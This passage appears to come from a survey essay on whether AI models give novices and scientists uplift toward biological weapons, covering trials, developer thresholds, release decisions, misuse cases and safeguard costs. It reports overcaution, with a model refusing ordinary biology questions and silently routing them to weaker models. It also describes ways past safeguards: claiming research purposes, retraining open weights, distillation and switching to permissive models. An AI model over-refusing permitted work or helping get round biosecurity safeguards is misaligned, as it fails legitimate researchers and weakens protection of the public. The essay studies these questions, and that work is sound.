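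Counting only the last attempt may also exaggerate the role of bad advice. Someone might start with the right pieces, fail because of poor technique, conclude that the plan was wrong and switch to a worse one. That failure would count as bad planning in the recount. Nobody who succeeded could be counted this way, since success required the right pieces.

A larger difficulty is that the recount covers only the LLM group, while uplift is measured by comparing that group with the internet group. In the original trial, both groups were counted as requesting correct materials at similar rates. If the same generous counting hid just as many wrong choices in the internet group, then LLMs neither helped nor hurt their users in choosing materials. That result would still support the view that better models could help, but establishing it requires the same notebook check for both groups.

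The recount does show that the trial cannot separate the effect of tacit knowledge from other causes of failure, because many novices failed for a reason that a better model could remove. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

In a companion article from SecureBio, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) challenge the sceptics' argument more directly. They object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the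 simplest kinds of misuse do not require it. Their evidence includes the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the school pupils who take part in genetic-engineering competitions.

Most of those students had teachers, however, which a novice with only a chatbot would not have. The Active Site trial is a better test, and its results partly support both sides. Over half of the unsupervised internet users learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, as Jia and colleagues would expect. But hardly anyone in either group completed three tasks that are routine for a trained biologist. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much time an attacker would have, and partly about whether an attack needs only the skills that people learn quickly.

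A wet-lab trial with 2026 models would test whether correcting the advice is enough, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. The best evidence on what novices can do in the lab therefore comes from models more than a year old. Newer models have begun to correct one kind of fault that held back users of those older models.

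## The case for acting before there is proof, and how later models were released

Developers released those newer models before anyone had published a laboratory trial of them, so they had to choose safeguards without knowing how much the models would help a novice. The International AI Safety Report 2025 calls this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove unnecessary, but AI may improve suddenly and leave no time to prepare. With biological weapons, waiting for the most conclusive evidence could also mean waiting until someone has carried out an attack.

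The survey described a partial solution, which is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger what response. Developers do this with capability thresholds, levels of ability that they have said will lead to stronger safeguards. They also need a rule for when test results are inconclusive. A company can wait to add safeguards until its tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, or add them once its tests can no longer rule that out. The first rule leaves the public at risk while the company is uncertain, whereas the second may burden the company and its customers with unnecessary safeguards. During 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both applied the second rule to biological weapons.

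### The releases of 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI gave it the same "medium" rating as o1, but warned in the system card that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would raise their rating to "high".

Anthropic was the first to act on such a doubt. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NBC DFW reported at the time that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was that capable. Anthropic later called the move "a precautionary decision", prompted by the model's better results in its tests.

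In one of those tests, which Anthropic described in the Opus 4 system card, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about two and a half times the 25% scored by those with only the internet. RAND and OpenAI had found no gap close to this size with the models of 2023. However, the groups were small, and a plan can earn most of the marks and still lack an essential step, so a score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of success.

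ASL-3 combines restrictions on what the model will help with and security against theft of the model. In a later risk report, Anthropic lists the main parts: classifiers that check conversations as they happen, monitoring afterwards, controls on who has access, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and protection of the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

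OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, and again in August about GPT-5. According to Bengio's First Key Update, OpenAI applied its "High capability" safeguards to both because it could not rule out that they would help novices create biological weapons, although it had no definitive evidence that they would. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because it judged that the model's technical knowledge was an early warning sign, which is a reason to act before a model reaches the threshold.

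Three competitors restricted their best models in less than three months. Restrictions annoy customers, so the decisions are some evidence that the companies took their test results seriously, but weaker evidence that the models were dangerous, since the companies watch one another and a reputation for powerful models is good for business.

### How the survey's judgement moved

In January 2025 the survey's summary box described the usefulness of AI plans to novices as "uncertain". In October, the Key Update's box stated that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats", while also strengthening defences. The Update's section on biology used the more cautious wording "could soon" and reported "significant debate" about whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers. In both January and October, the box made a stronger claim than the main text.

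The new evidence in October was about what models could do, and it included no new study of novices doing lab work. Bengio and the other writers cited the Virology Capabilities Test and AI "co-scientists" that could handle some research tasks, such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments. They also warned that users could get past many safeguards, for example by claiming to be doing legitimate research.

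In February 2026, the second full edition reported that several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices. By then, the companies' decisions had become part of the case for acting before there is proof. But OpenAI took its precautions because of its own test results, so the precautions add no evidence beyond the tests themselves.

### The second threshold

Anthropic has since become more definite about novices. It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. In its summary of the Claude Mythos 5.1 tests, Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities. In May 2025 it had said only that it could not rule out something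 similar for Opus 4. The new judgement goes beyond what researchers have shown in a laboratory, since the Active Site trial used models from 2025.

The doubt now is about whether models reach CB-2. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It reached the same decision on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

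Anthropic has responded by selling the same underlying model in two forms, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos. The threshold now helps decide who gets which version, and a doubtful result need not stop a release.

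The system card for the 5.2 models, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, describes a trial with expert teams. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results. Participants worked on two harmless scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days (120 hours, at eight hours a day), compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5.

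These are impressions and estimates, though, and the quoted results include no comparison group that worked without the model. Experts with Mythos 5.2 could produce in two days what might otherwise take three weeks, but the same graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but that it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach CB-2.

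The rules OpenAI adopted in 2025 also distinguish two levels. "High" covers help that lets novices create known threats, and "Critical" includes enabling experts to develop highly dangerous new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biological tests for each level. SecureBio, an outside tester, found in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model was highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump in biology.

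On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Those filters cover both biology and cybersecurity, so the pause does not by itself show that Anthropic had learned something new about biological weapons.

### Scientists who used Claude

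Tests show what a model can do, but not whether anyone tries to misuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published such evidence before. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

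Two cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous. In the first, Anthropic's classifier blocked every request related to a grant application for work at a military research institute. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design.

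In the third case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The research concerned how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The classifiers did not block the proposal because it focused on weakening a virus. The other two scientists were designing or modifying toxins, largely for medical purposes, in state-supported programmes. One of them asked Claude to keep the identity of the materials vague in progress reports. The classifiers hardly interfered with either project, since Anthropic had built them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

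Anthropic does not claim that any of the five intended harm. All of them had hidden their locations, but Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries, so they had a reason to do this even if their work was innocent. Even an honest account of someone's intentions might not show whether their work was helping to make weapons, since thousands of scientists in the Soviet weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

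News coverage made the cases sound more definite. In the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz wrote of "several potential plots", though he also reported that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) that Anthropic had blocked the scientists. Anthropic did ban accounts, but Claude had already helped with the research in four of the five cases, and the operator behind the first case returned within days.

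The cases do not measure uplift either, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude. An hour's work on a grant application may have saved a week of writing without changing the laboratory work. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the five cases are not evidence of an imminent threat "currently uplifted by Claude".

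Trained scientists are a different concern from novices because they already have the laboratory, colleagues and practical skill that the sceptics say a chatbot cannot supply. Suppose a trained team has an 80% chance of making a sound plan and a 50% chance of completing the remaining steps. If AI raises the first figure to 90%, the overall chance of success rises from 40% to 45%. That gain of five percentage points compares with 0.4 points in the earlier invented example, where the person had only a 1% chance of completing those steps.

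However, trained scientists are far fewer than novices, and hardly any want a weapon. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University points out that people with the skill don't necessarily want to use it. Many more people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the one in 2001, which killed five people. That record is reassuring about individuals but less informative about state programmes, which don't depend on one person's wish to attack.

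### Is doubt a good enough reason?

Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that the studies available then were too weak to show that AI raised biological risk. Weak evidence is also a problem for the developers' rule, because a company with limited tests may be unable to rule out a risk even when its model is harmless. The Active Site trial found no significant benefit from LLMs, but its results did not exclude the possibility that they doubled the success rate. A rule that requires developers to rule out the risk will therefore cover almost every capable model, and so will not separate the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones.

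The usual reply is that a small chance of a very large harm can justify a modest cost. Let p be the chance that the model really would help attackers, L the harm to expect if it does, r the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

p × r × L > C

With invented figures of 5% for p, one half for r and $10 billion for L, the left side is $250 million. A company that is 95% sure its model is harmless should still accept safeguards that cost less than $250 million. But the critics are partly right, because "cannot rule out" means only that p is above zero, and L is even harder to estimate. The argument therefore supports cheap measures much better than expensive ones. It is also stronger for measures that a company can undo.

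There are signs of a move away from judging only whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 that puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which practical bottlenecks a model reduces. Warning levels would at least make a company state what had changed, while an overall assessment leaves it more room to decide afterwards what its results mean.

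### Who judges the tests

Developers set the thresholds, choose the tests, interpret the results and then sell the model. They can also change the thresholds, as Anthropic did for new biological and chemical weapons in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said clearly what result would have crossed it. Without knowing that, outsiders can't tell whether a developer made its decision out of caution or convenience.

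*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger studies with people and commission independent risk assessments. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test the company had introduced since May 2026.

Outside testing can change a release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 22 days before the public release, though the decision to release remained OpenAI's. It found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. Versions with the full safeguards always refused, so the fault was in one of two layers of protection. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request with the filters off.

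Governments have not yet offered a better process. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how officials' concerns about the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model were passed along informally. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. SecureBio fears that officials will improvise in a similar way over a biological danger they understand less well.

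### The cost to ordinary research

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. If one request in a million is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block about 10,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one sent.

After Anthropic released Fable 5, *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, complained in June that the model refused any question about biology. At first Anthropic passed such questions to weaker models without telling the user, but it stopped after protests. The newsletter added that the UK AI Security Institute had already found a way past the safeguards, which suggests that they could frustrate honest users and still fail to stop skilled attackers.

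*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August. Fable still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Supporters of early action can point out that the company corrected an excessive precaution within months, while a successful attack can't be undone. But the remaining blocks affect people who study dangerous viruses to make vaccines.

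Developers' main answer is to vet users. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes "trust-based access" to a model for the life sciences. Anthropic concluded from its five cases that vetting was the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because no filter can detect a scientist's intentions from a technical question. Vetting establishes who is asking and who is answerable, but it can't detect intentions either. One of the scientists in the virus cases worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional setting.

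### Models that nobody can recall

All of these safeguards work only if the developer runs the model. When a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them, retrain the model to stop refusing and keep using it even if the company later withdraws it. Stricter rules at Anthropic and OpenAI may then push determined users to other models. Similarly, the platform behind the first of Anthropic's five cases used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

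Developers can also copy a guarded model's abilities without its safeguards by training a weaker model on its answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic found that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contained little biology, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but the mechanism it describes would apply to any company's model.

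If open models lag behind the leading models, safeguards on the leading models can still give governments time, which they could use to improve the screening of DNA orders or prepare vaccines. For open models, the case for acting early is strongest before release, because afterwards the developer can no longer choose to withhold the weights. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology. It found that the copy did not reach its "High" capability level, and published the model's weights.
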